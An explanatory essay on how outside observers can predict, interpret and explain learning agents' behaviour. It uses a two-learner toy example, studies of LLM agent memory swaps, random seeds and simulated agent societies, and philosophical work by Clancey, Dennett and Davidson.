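# Explaining an artificial agent's learned behaviour from the outside

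## What does it mean to explain an agent from the outside?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, warehouse robots and assistants that book travel over the web are all agents. Many agents learn, so what they do today depends partly on what has happened to them before, and two agents with identical code can behave differently. A third-person explanation accounts for an agent's behaviour using only what someone other than the agent can examine. "Outside" refers to who is explaining, so an engineer who opens the program and reads its memory is still an outsider.

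Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) point out in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that philosophers usually define agents more strictly than computer scientists do. For philosophers, some things must be "up to" an agent, which rules out an electric door even though it senses people and reacts to them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil add that an agent's actions must relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual, and they judged that the language models of 2024 did not yet qualify. The computer scientists' looser definition is enough here, since one can ask why a system did something without first settling whether the choice was really its own.

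### Policy, weights, memory and context

An agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent can learn a policy through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network that generates text, decides which tools to use and how. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only those that can choose tools and make substantial changes in their environment, which excludes systems that only converse. The model's weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Its context is the text available to it when it makes a decision, such as instructions, recent conversation and tool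 output. Agent memory is text or data that the agent stores between sessions and reads later.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, put these parts together in one formula. In words:

probability of an action = π(action | weights, instruction, observation, retrieved memory)

Here π is the policy. The weights stay frozen while the agent works, and the model on its own is stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one call to the next. Unless somebody retrains the model, whatever such an agent picks up on the job has to sit in its memory or its context. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, adds a second formula for how the memory changes:

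new memory = U(old memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

U is the rule for updating memory, and it may add, summarise, merge or delete entries. The two formulas form a loop because the agent's decisions affect what goes into memory, and the contents of memory affect later decisions. One bad entry can therefore spoil many later steps.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes text-like memory from memory in the weights and from "latent" memory in the network's internal activity. An agent's state, as used here, is everything it carries into its next decision: its weights, stored memory and current context. Its individual history is everything it has gone through, in order, that could have changed it, including its training.

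### Two learners with the same code

A very small example shows how history and state differ. Take two copies of a learner that can choose between options A and B. Each copy starts by valuing both options at 0.5. After every payoff it moves the value of the option it tried halfway towards that payoff:

new value = old value + ½ × (payoff − old value)

The experimenter makes each copy try A twice and then lets it choose freely. Each copy picks whichever option has the higher value. In the two tries of A, one copy gets a payoff of 1 and then 0, while the other gets 0 and then 1.

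| | A at the start | A after one payoff | A after two payoffs | B | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early winner | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | B |
| Late winner | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |

The code is the same in both cases, and so are the experiences, two trials of A with one payoff of 1 and one of 0. Only the order of the payoffs differs, and this changes the choice. The final value of A is a quarter of the starting value, plus a quarter of the first payoff, plus half of the second, so the second payoff counts twice as much as the first. A learner that kept a plain average of its payoffs would have ended at 0.5 whatever the order. Whether a piece of history matters therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the history.

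The difference can also reinforce itself, in a small version of Du's loop. Suppose B always gives a reward of exactly 0.5. The early winner then keeps choosing B, because B's value never drops below A's, and it never gathers the evidence that might have raised its estimate of A.

### History works through the state

When the early winner chooses, its two payoffs are in the past. It now has only two numbers, 0.375 for A and 0.5 for B, and a rule to pick the higher. Anyone who knows the numbers and the rule can predict that it will choose B without knowing about the payoffs. In the language of causal reasoning, the state screens off the history, meaning that the history adds nothing to the prediction once the observer knows the state.

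P(action | state, situation, history) = P(action | state, situation)

In *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, Ortega (2024) applies the same idea to imitation. Someone demonstrating a task may have an intention that the onlooker cannot see. If that intention is a fixed function of a context the onlooker can see, the context screens it off, so the onlooker loses nothing by not knowing the intention.

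The equation is close to true by definition, since the state includes everything that the agent carries forward. It is useful in practice because observers easily leave out part of the state. If an observer treats a language-model agent's weights as its whole state, history will still improve the predictions, because the weights don't include the agent's memory and context. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that two agents can share a persona but accumulate different memories. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), an agent restarted with another agent's memory and conversation state behaved like that other agent from its next turn. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which a new model takes over an old history, and hypothesises that the inherited text passes on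 the old model's reasoning patterns and tool-use habits.

An observer who knows the agent's state and policy can work out only the probabilities of its next action. Predicting later actions also requires the update rule and some idea of how the world will respond, because each result changes the state again. The past can also affect the agent's behaviour through changes in the world. If the agent deleted a file last week, the file is gone whatever the agent's memory contains, but its absence is part of the agent's current situation, which the equation already includes.

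Working backwards from state to history is much harder. A value of 0.375 could come from a payoff of 1 followed by a payoff of 0, from a single payoff of 0.25, or from a programmer who typed the number in. An observer who knows that the learner started at 0.5 and received exactly two payoffs, each either 0 or 1, can work out their order, but only because those assumptions are so strong. Even they would not be enough for the learner with the plain average. Du describes agent memory as an attempt at a "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps what the agent needs for choosing well. A predictor doesn't need anything that a perfect summary of this kind leaves out, but someone explaining how the state arose might.

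### Prediction, interpretation and explanation

Understanding an agent can mean at least three things: predicting what it will do, interpreting its behaviour in terms of what it believes or wants, and explaining why it came to act as it does. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Researchers can already predict a model's behaviour without explaining it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains an external model to forecast how a reasoning model will behave from a single sample of its written reasoning. The training labels come from querying the target model at scale, so the method requires no human annotation, and no one produces an explanation at any point. The forecaster starts as a copy of the target and does worse when it starts from random weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a predictor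 that gives no reasons an oracle. One may believe an oracle because of its track record, but not because of anything it offers about the subject matter.

The two learners show that a wrong rule can have a good track record. Suppose an observer thinks they follow a cruder rule, which is to keep an option that has just yielded 1 and leave one that has just yielded 0. This rule correctly predicts both learners' first free choice. It would do so after any number of forced trials of A with payoffs of 0 or 1, so more data of this sort would only make the observer more confident. But if the early winner then gets 1, 1 and 0 from B, its value for B moves from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.4375. That is still above A's 0.375, so the learner stays with B, but the cruder rule predicts a switch to A. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that a scientific model may predict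 well because it captures a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. Tests on data of the same kind may not distinguish these cases.

Interpretation is looser still. It seems natural to say that the early winner believes B is the better option, which for this learner is shorthand for a comparison of two numbers. Much of the shorthand's appeal is that a person can use it without knowing the numbers. Philosophers call this way of predicting a system, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, the intentional stance. But choosing B is also consistent with wanting to avoid whichever option last gave no reward. Both interpretations predict the same choice, and neither explains how the learner came to make it.

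As for explanation, "why" is ambiguous. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions that one can ask about an animal's behaviour, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to AI. For the early winner they come out roughly as follows:

- Mechanism: it picks B because its stored value for A is lower than its stored value for B.
- Development: the payoff of 0 came last, and the learning rule gives the latest payoff the most weight.
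- Function: choosing by stored value tends to steer the learner towards options that pay.
- Evolution: programmers like rules that favour recent payoffs because they cope with a changing world. (For animals this is a question about ancestry, and for machines it becomes one about the incentives that shaped the dominant designs.)

These answers are compatible, but they need different evidence. Someone who can read the agent's state can find the mechanism there, but not the development.

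Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks, and according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they believe a model's internal mechanisms contain the reason for its prediction. The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra objects to studying only the finished model. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she argues that researchers who ignore a model's development can hardly tell a sound analysis from a merely pleasing story. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

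The toy case supports the mechanists' account of why the early winner now picks B. It also supports Saphra's point that people readily make up stories to explain a learner's state. An observer who sees that the early winner values A at 0.375 may well conclude that A has given it poor rewards. The record shows that its average reward from A was 0.5, the same as for the learner that prefers A.

### What an observer can use

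Behaviour is the most widely available evidence, and for many commercial systems it is nearly all that an outsider gets. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) want to make the study of agents' behaviour its own discipline, using systematic observation and deliberate interventions as in research on humans and animals. They argue that looking inside the model cannot be enough, because behaviour also depends on interaction history, social context and feedback. This is a good argument against studying only the weights, but a weaker one against studying them together with the agent's memory and context, which contain most of the interaction history that still matters.

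An onlooker sees an agent's choices and their outcomes but not the intention that links them, a gap that Ortega describes in terms of probabilities. If a demonstrator picks an option only when they know it will turn out well, the option looks excellent. An onlooker who copies the choice without that knowledge will do worse. The outcomes that usually follow the demonstrator's choice therefore differ from those that would follow if someone else made it.

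Answering the developmental question requires a record of the agent's history, such as its training data and its logs in order. Data attribution uses the same record to estimate how a model's behaviour would differ if particular training examples had been absent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that an agent's type lets an observer anticipate a range of likely behaviour, but that the agent isn't fully predictable because nobody can know its individual history in full. That seems right for humans and cats, but software is easier to log, so for artificial agents part of this limit may be due to incomplete record-keeping.

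A full log can also mislead by including things that no longer affect the agent. Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and periodically compresses its memory into summaries. On day one, somebody tells it never to call the production database directly. After a week and at least three rounds of summarising, that instruction may well have dropped out of its memory, and the agent calls the database. Someone predicting from the log, which still contains the instruction, would have expected the agent not to call it.

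The internal state avoids this problem, because it contains only what the agent still has. Stored memory is often plain text and easy to read. Anyone with access can also copy and measure the weights, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as a problem that is still unsolved. An observer with access to the whole state can nevertheless predict the agent's behaviour well without understanding it, by running a copy and seeing what it does. Alisch and colleagues did this when they froze copies of their agents at intervals and questioned them outside the running simulation.

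People can also ask a language-model agent why it did something. The answer may be informative, but it comes from the same policy as the agent's other behaviour, so it needs checking too. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to make their behaviour and their stated rules agree, credits a stated rule only if it helps a third party predict behaviour that they could not have predicted without it. Training the model to act on its rules raised the accuracy of a predictor that never saw those rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. The behaviour had drifted towards a generic, well-aligned default that was easy to guess, so the stated rules could improve predictions less.

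## How far does individual history change what an agent does?

An agent's past can affect its behaviour only through what it leaves in the agent's state or surroundings. To measure how large this effect is, a researcher has to vary the history while keeping everything else the same. This is close to impossible with people but fairly easy with software, because a researcher can start many copies of an agent from the same point, give one agent's memory to another, or retrain the same model with different random numbers.

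### Agents that start out alike

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, placed ten agents, all using the language model Llama 2, on an empty grid of 50 by 50 cells. The agents started with no personalities or memories and differed only in their names and positions. At each step, an agent sent a message to any agents within five cells, wrote a summary of its situation to serve as its memory, and chose a move.

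The agents soon wrote about caves, hills and hidden treasure that did not exist, and these inventions spread among neighbours. One agent introduced three hashtags in the first step. A neighbour adopted them, and so did another agent that joined the group later.

Before and after the 100 steps, the agents took the Myers-Briggs test, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents started with the same type. By the end, the group had five types, and every agent's type had changed.

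This probably overstates how far the agents grew apart. At the start they scored close to 50% on three of the test's four scales, so a few changed answers could give an agent a new type. Takata and colleagues also repeated the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges. Agents that could not exchange messages developed fewer types, which suggests that interaction contributes to the differences. But the most common final type was the same at every range, so the agents partly changed in the same direction.

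Differences between groups can also arise without any individual changing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) finds that communities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can develop distinct writing styles purely through sorting, as agents join communities that already write the way they do. Sorting cannot fully explain the differences among Takata's agents, because at first they had almost no differences to sort by.

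### Ten runs of the same world

Alisch and colleagues studied a richer world and ran it in full ten times. It had fifty agents, each with a fixed persona (a character description in its instructions) and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and they woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity.

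Every run began with the same personas, empty memories and the same model, Qwen3.5-122B. The runs diverged only because the model chooses its words partly at random, which also affects the timing of the agents' turns. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the researchers gave personality and behaviour tests to frozen copies of every agent, so the tests could not become part of the original agents' history.

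The ten societies developed in much the same way. Almost all the agents were in contact during the first hours, then most pairs fell silent and a few kept talking. Of 37 measures of a whole world, such as the chance that a conversation continues, 32 were stable across the runs. A measure counted as stable if its standard deviation across runs was less than 0.71 times its mean, which is a lenient standard, but of the 31 stable measures that Alisch and colleagues plot, 23 had a standard deviation below a quarter of the mean. The five unstable measures mostly describe whether similar agents tend to associate, and their averages were close to zero, which makes the standard hard to meet.

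Which agents paired up varied much more from run to run. Alisch and colleagues call two agents a sustained pair if they are in contact for at least seven hours in a row. A typical run had about 81 sustained pairs out of 1,225 possible pairs. Over the ten runs, 544 different pairs were sustained at least once, but 370 of them were sustained in only one run.

Just 23 pairs formed in four or more runs. If each agent kept its number of partners but the partners were random, we would expect about 12. Something about the personas therefore makes certain pairs more likely to form, though the effect is not strong. In ten runs with a different model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed four times.

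Similarity on the personality tests did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs in which both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions during their first two hours of contact were 1.24 times as likely as usual to last, but this added almost nothing to a prediction based on how much the two agents talked during those hours.

### Swapping memories and personas

The ten runs show how much histories can differ, but not how much a history changes an agent. To test this, Alisch and colleagues ran another world with a 51st agent, which had a strongly authoritarian persona and test results far from the other agents'. They gave its memory to copies of twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also gave the authoritarian persona each ordinary agent's memory in turn.

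The table shows how far each combination was from the centre of the ordinary population, across 105 measures. A score of 1 equals the authoritarian agent's greatest distance from that centre.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

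A simple formula turns these distances into a share:

share of the way to the donor = (score after swap − recipient's usual score) ÷ (donor's usual score − recipient's usual score)

This share is 59% for an ordinary agent that receives the authoritarian memory, or (0.604 − 0.187) ÷ (0.898 − 0.187), and 53% for one that receives the authoritarian persona and keeps its own memory. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. The memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. The gap is small, though one of this size would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02).

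The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate parts of the difference between the agents. One likely reason is that the authoritarian agent chose what to record in its memory and how to word it, so the memory contains some of the persona as well as the events. The experiment shows that accumulated text can move an agent more than halfway towards another, but not that the events alone would do so. A cleaner test would swap memories between copies of the *same* persona from different runs, so that only their histories differed.

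All twenty swaps also used the same donor, in one world with one model. The donor was an extreme case, and an ordinary neighbour's memory might have much less effect. Some evidence suggests that the choice of memory matters. Twenty different memories under the authoritarian persona produced a wider spread of results than the authoritarian memory did under twenty different personas (standard deviations of 0.075 and 0.043).

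### Restarting the world after a swap

To study the agents' conduct as well as their test answers, Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world for 24 hours. One version was unchanged, while in others two agents had swapped memories and conversation histories but kept their personas.

By then the authoritarian agent had stopped acting. The ordinary agent took 49 actions in the unchanged version, but none when it carried the authoritarian agent's memory and conversations. It still wrote its reasoning each time it woke, and all 45 of these passages were closer to the authoritarian agent's writing than to its own. Giving the authoritarian agent the ordinary agent's memory and conversations had a weaker effect on activity, raising its actions from none to four.

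Swapping the memories and conversations of two sociable agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, also affected other agents. Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 messages to other agents instead of 53, many of them to Leonard's old partners. Leonard's regular partner Mary stopped writing to his account and began writing to Jacquelynn's. But Leonard's account still followed Mary on the public feed, so it kept seeing and answering her posts. Some of an agent's history, such as whom its account follows, is stored in its surroundings, so a memory transplant doesn't move it.

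These restarts moved memory and conversation history together, so they can't show which of the two caused the effect. They also covered only two pairs of agents. When the sociable pair swapped personas instead, their level of activity changed about as much as it had when they swapped memories. The traits they expressed and their choice between public posts and private messages hardly changed.

### The same history in a different model

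*New Model, Old Habits* measures how taking over another model's history affects a model on series of linked tasks, such as buying several products that have to work together. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B normally scored almost 50 percentage points below the larger Qwen3.5-27B, but it gained about 35 points when it continued from the larger model's history.

Part of that gain came from inheriting better purchases. But the pattern persisted in a weaker form across the study's three pairs of models when the researchers compared only runs with identical earlier successes and failures. Habits also seem to transfer. The larger model usually mentions budgets and checks its work more than the small one, but after inheriting the small model's record, it did so hardly more often than the small model.

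Replacing the record with summaries weakened the transfer of habits. It also roughly halved the average score of the small model that inherited from the larger one, from 28.6 to 14.7 across three kinds of task. Two agents with the same history can therefore act differently if one has the full transcript and the other has only a summary.

The effect of a memory also depends on how the model interprets it. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents cooperated 90% of the time with no memory, 26% when they could see their last encounter with each neighbour, and 8% when they could see the last three.

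The agents' stated reasoning became more negative as their memories grew longer. But when Hishiki and colleagues left out the personality scores they had given the agents, cooperation largely persisted. A longer memory can therefore greatly change behaviour without making the agents more different from one another, since here it pushed most of them towards defection.

### The same observation, encoded differently

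The memories described so far are text that an observer can read. An agent can also carry its history in internal numbers that change slowly and affect how it processes new information. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, built a small agent with twelve such numbers. The agent moved around a grid where some zones gave noisier observations than others. It received no external reward and learned by predicting what it would observe next, which led it to settle in the quietest zone.

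Pae tested the slow variable for hysteresis, meaning that a system's response depends on how it reached its present conditions. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has hysteresis. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

Pae switched the noise between its original arrangement (A) and the mirror image (B) every 40 steps, and reduced the twelve numbers to a single score, their position along the line from the variable's average in A to its average in B. Pae then lined up the switches in each direction separately and took the typical path of the score after each, using medians over five training runs. The variable drifted gradually after a switch, and the paths for the two directions had different shapes. If it reflected only present conditions, it would have jumped to its new level immediately in both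 directions. The randomness of the agent's choices, measured in the same way, hardly depended on the direction of the switch.

Pae argues that such hysteresis is a measurable signature of "perspective-like subjectivity". The test is reasonable evidence that the variable retains something of the past, though this is unsurprising because the training penalises the variable for changing quickly. It is very weak evidence of experience, because a running average would also rise after one switch and fall after the other, and nobody thinks a running average has a point of view. Pae concedes that the result "does not amount to full subjectivity".

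In a second model, the slow variable affects perception itself. Pae (2026), in *Same World, Differently Given*, lets it adjust each of the 16 numbers that encode an observation:

encoded value = (1 + γ) × raw value + β

Both γ and β depend on the slow variable. If the raw value is 0.5 and β is zero, a γ of 0.2 gives 0.6 and a γ of −0.2 gives 0.4, so two agents can receive the same input and encode it differently. To test this, Pae passed 25 fixed observations through the encoder twice, once with the slow variable set to zero and once with it as experience had left it. The main direction along which the encodings varied turned by a median of 25.5 degrees, and by at least 14.7 degrees in all 30 runs.

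This shows that the slow variable changes the encoding, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a particular experience. To test for such an effect, Pae compared agents that had gone through a period of distorted observations with agents that had not. Afterwards, the variable's rate of change fell more in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

The agents spent their time in almost the same places before and after the disturbance. Pae had frozen the part of the network that chooses actions, which partly explains this stability. Still, an observer who watched only the agents' movements would have missed the change in how they encoded the world.

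*Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) provides a tighter comparison. Pae kept the trained weights fixed, disturbed an internal "bodily" signal for 20 steps, and compared the slow variable with that of an undisturbed run over the next 80 steps. The slow variable was displaced by a median of 0.25, compared with 0.04 in agents whose slow variable received no information about errors in predicting the body. However, the bodily signal keeps 99.5% of its value from one step to the next, so unless the agent moved differently after the disturbance, about two-thirds of the change in the signal remained when the measurement ended. The displacement may therefore partly reflect a bodily signal that had not yet returned to normal.

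The same study shows that an agent can learn something without its behaviour showing much of it. In some agents, predictions about their own bodies were not linked to their choice of actions. These agents learned as well as the others which moves would be good for them, but spent only 38% of their time in the best zone, compared with 69% for the others.

### Training the same model twice

A random seed is a number that determines a computer's sequence of random choices. In training a language model, it typically sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Data order is part of the model's individual history, while the starting weights are more like an innate trait. Training the model again with only the seed changed shows how much difference these chance factors make.

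Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models with a billion weights each on the same data, using different seeds, and then trained a classifier to tell which model had written a given text. It was right 46% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The same kind of classifier was right 85% of the time for six publicly available models from different families, where guessing would give 17%. So the models trained the same way had recognisable but faint styles, which differed mostly in how often they used particular words.

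These differences faded with more training, whether the models had started with different weights or been trained on the data in a different order. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a more complicated pattern when they compared the probabilities that models assigned to each next word or word fragment. The models became sharply more alike early in training, then moved apart. The larger models then slowly converged again, more quickly the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did.

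Even when agents come to behave alike, each may keep an internal trace of its own history. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a statistical test can still match a trained model to its starting weights and distinguish it from a model that started with different weights but saw the same data in the same order.

Average ability varies little between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tests. Narrower measures varied more, with scores on a test of grammar differing by 1.6 points. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training generally followed a very consistent course, but a few runs were clear outliers. Someone who studies only one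 run cannot tell whether it is an outlier.

An agent's dispositions are perhaps closer to what people mean by its character than its test scores are. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They repeated fine-tuning, the last stage of training, with three different seeds. Changing the seed altered the biases a little, slightly more than it altered the models' factual knowledge.

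Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each of two models on the data originally used for the other. The resulting biases depended more on the starting model than on the fine-tuning data. By this measure, early training affects these biases more than later training does, although early training also uses far more data.

The effect of the seed also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains political preferences into three models by five methods. The typical spread between seeds was about six times as large in the least stable combination of model and method as in the most stable one. When a model learns from rewards for its own answers, a different seed can lead to different answers and therefore different rewards. The same feedback kept the early winner choosing B in the two-learner example.

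### How much is common and how much is individual?

How much an agent's history explains depends on which agents one compares, so no single percentage applies. History will explain little of the difference between fifty agents with similar experiences, however sensitive they are to those experiences, but it may explain a great deal if one of them has spent days as the local authoritarian. Geneticists have the same problem with heritability, the share of variation due to genes, which can differ widely from one population to another. The 59% from the memory swaps comes from one unusual donor, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for two office assistants that have worked for different managers.

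The evidence broadly suggests that agents of the same design behave mostly alike on average. Retraining a model with a new seed usually changes its average test score by a fraction of a point, and rerunning a society of fifty agents produces a network of much the same shape. The details of agents' behaviour vary far more, especially when they keep long written memories and their choices affect what happens to them next. In Alisch's worlds, about two-thirds of the pairs that formed lasting contacts did so in only one run out of ten.

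An observer who knows the design could therefore predict with some confidence that most of the fifty agents' conversations will die out. But predicting which agent Mary will write to tomorrow would require knowing what has happened in this run, or at least reading the memories it left.

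## Can an observer describe behaviour in the agent's own terms?

Alisch and colleagues used a category of their own when they counted "sustained pairs" among their fifty agents. An agent could belong to such a pair without storing anything that distinguished its partner from its other contacts. A frame of reference is the set of distinctions and concepts that someone uses to describe a situation. The observer and the agent's designer each have one. The agent may have one too, at least in the sense that it responds to some situations alike and to others differently. A description in the observer's frame can predict an agent's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the agent is responding to.

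### Where is the knowledge?

Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, argued that AI researchers and cognitive scientists routinely confused the observer's frame of reference with the agent's. They described a pattern in an agent's behaviour in their own vocabulary, then took the description to be a structure inside the agent that caused the behaviour. This mistake is easy to make even with a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. An observer who sees the room stay around 20 degrees may conclude that the thermostat has a target of 20, but the device contains only the two switching points.

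Clancey asked where an agent's knowledge is, and found four answers in the research of the time. The traditional answer was that it is in the robot's memory, where "robot" means any program that models a thinker. Designers wrote down facts, plans and rules of grammar for the program to consult. The observer's description can match the contents of such a program because the designers wrote that description into it.

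Rosenschein, a robotics researcher, instead located the knowledge in the designer's specification, a formal account of how the machine's states should correspond to the state of the world. Rosenschein wrote this specification and then turned it into a digital circuit. The finished circuit contains no statements about the world, so an observer would need the designer's notes to know what a particular state stood for.

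Agre saw knowledge as the capacity to maintain a certain relation to the surroundings. His program played a video game that involved kicking ice cubes at bees, and one of its internal terms was "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with". Clancey calls such terms indexical because what they refer to depends on who is acting and when, as with "here" and "now". They are also functional, because they identify a thing by its use. An observer would more naturally number the ice cubes. The program would then look erratic to the observer, responding to cube 7 at one moment and ignoring it the next, even though it was following the same rule throughout in its own terms.

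The last answer is that the observer attributes the knowledge to the agent. Clancey's example is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in gardens. Viewers saw figures arranged in depth, but AARON kept no image of the drawing it was producing and did not plan the details. It generated each line by comparing the drawing so far with a desired end state, following simple rules for a flat surface such as "find enough space". The apparent depth was a by-product of those rules. A critic who credited AARON with a grasp of three-dimensional space would have been wrong about how the program worked, even though the description fit the drawings.

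Clancey saw the move away from stored descriptions as progress, but thought all these programs still depended on their designers' concepts. Agre himself, for example, decided that the world contained ice cubes and bees. In Clancey's view, such a program reacts to its sensors but never forms a new way of seeing the world. Clancey ends the paper by asking how far designers can remove their own commitments from the machine.

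The designers of a neural network choose its inputs, its training data and what to reward, but not its concepts. This makes the observer's job harder, because there is no longer a designer who knows what each part of the network stands for.

### The intentional stance

An observer might give up on the agent's own terms and settle for whatever terms predict its behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends a version of this. Dennett starts with two other ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designer built it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. (This fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium.) When neither is practical, there is the intentional stance:

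1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

The observer uses the agent's history to work out its beliefs. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. We don't readily accept, for example, that someone who watched another person load a gun thought it was empty. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as circumstances require.

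This rule can fail to explain why the two learners with the same code chose differently. Both saw option A pay out once in two tries, so an observer who looks only at how often A paid would attribute the same belief about A to both. The observer could predict their choices correctly by supposing that both "believe" recent payoffs are a better guide than old ones, but nobody would have a reason to suppose this without knowing the learning rule or having seen the choices.

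One can apply the intentional stance to anything. Dennett suggests that one could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that. The stance is much more useful for a chess player. A typical position offers a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and a competent player will probably choose one of those.

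Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But if they never thought of this as placing an order, they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that the patterns we describe as beliefs and desires are objectively there. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is a matter of fact.

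An observer's description of an agent's behaviour may still not be in the agent's own terms. Dennett denies that a thermostat has any concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so we can say at most that it registers some quantity as too high or too low. If engineers give it more ways to sense the room and act on it, fewer interpretations will fit. In a rich enough system, only one may fit in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations of the same person might predict that person's behaviour about equally well.

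The choice between interpretations matters most in new situations. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) applies Dennett's intentional stance to AI systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that success in observed circumstances doesn't by itself justify predictions about very different ones. jbkjr agrees that such predictions would require further assumptions about how the system works inside. For example, an observer who assumes the thermostat has a target of 20 degrees will expect the heating to be off at 20.5, but if the room is warming up, the heating is still on.

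### Radical interpretation and charity

An observer who hopes to learn an agent's terms from its words first has to work out what the words mean. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone shouts "Gavagai!" The linguist guesses that the speaker is remarking on the rabbit, because that is what the linguist would have done.

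Donald Davidson, whose mentor was Quine, developed this into an account of how anyone understands anyone else, which Davidson called radical interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when a rabbit is in view.
2. After many such cases, the interpreter concludes that speakers hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
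3. The interpreter takes this as evidence that "Gavagai!" *is* true when, and only when, the speaker can see a rabbit.

The conclusion depends on speakers usually being right about rabbits. Whether people hold a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose somebody shouts "Gavagai!" at a hare. The word may apply to hares as well as rabbits, or the speaker may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit.

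Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position. Davidson thinks that if we can't find enough consistency in a creature's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret, so charity is a requirement for interpretation rather than a kindness. The interpreter should still attribute a false belief when the speaker's history and psychology make that more reasonable. In more careful statements of the method, Davidson applies it to one individual over a given period, which suits agents that keep changing with experience.

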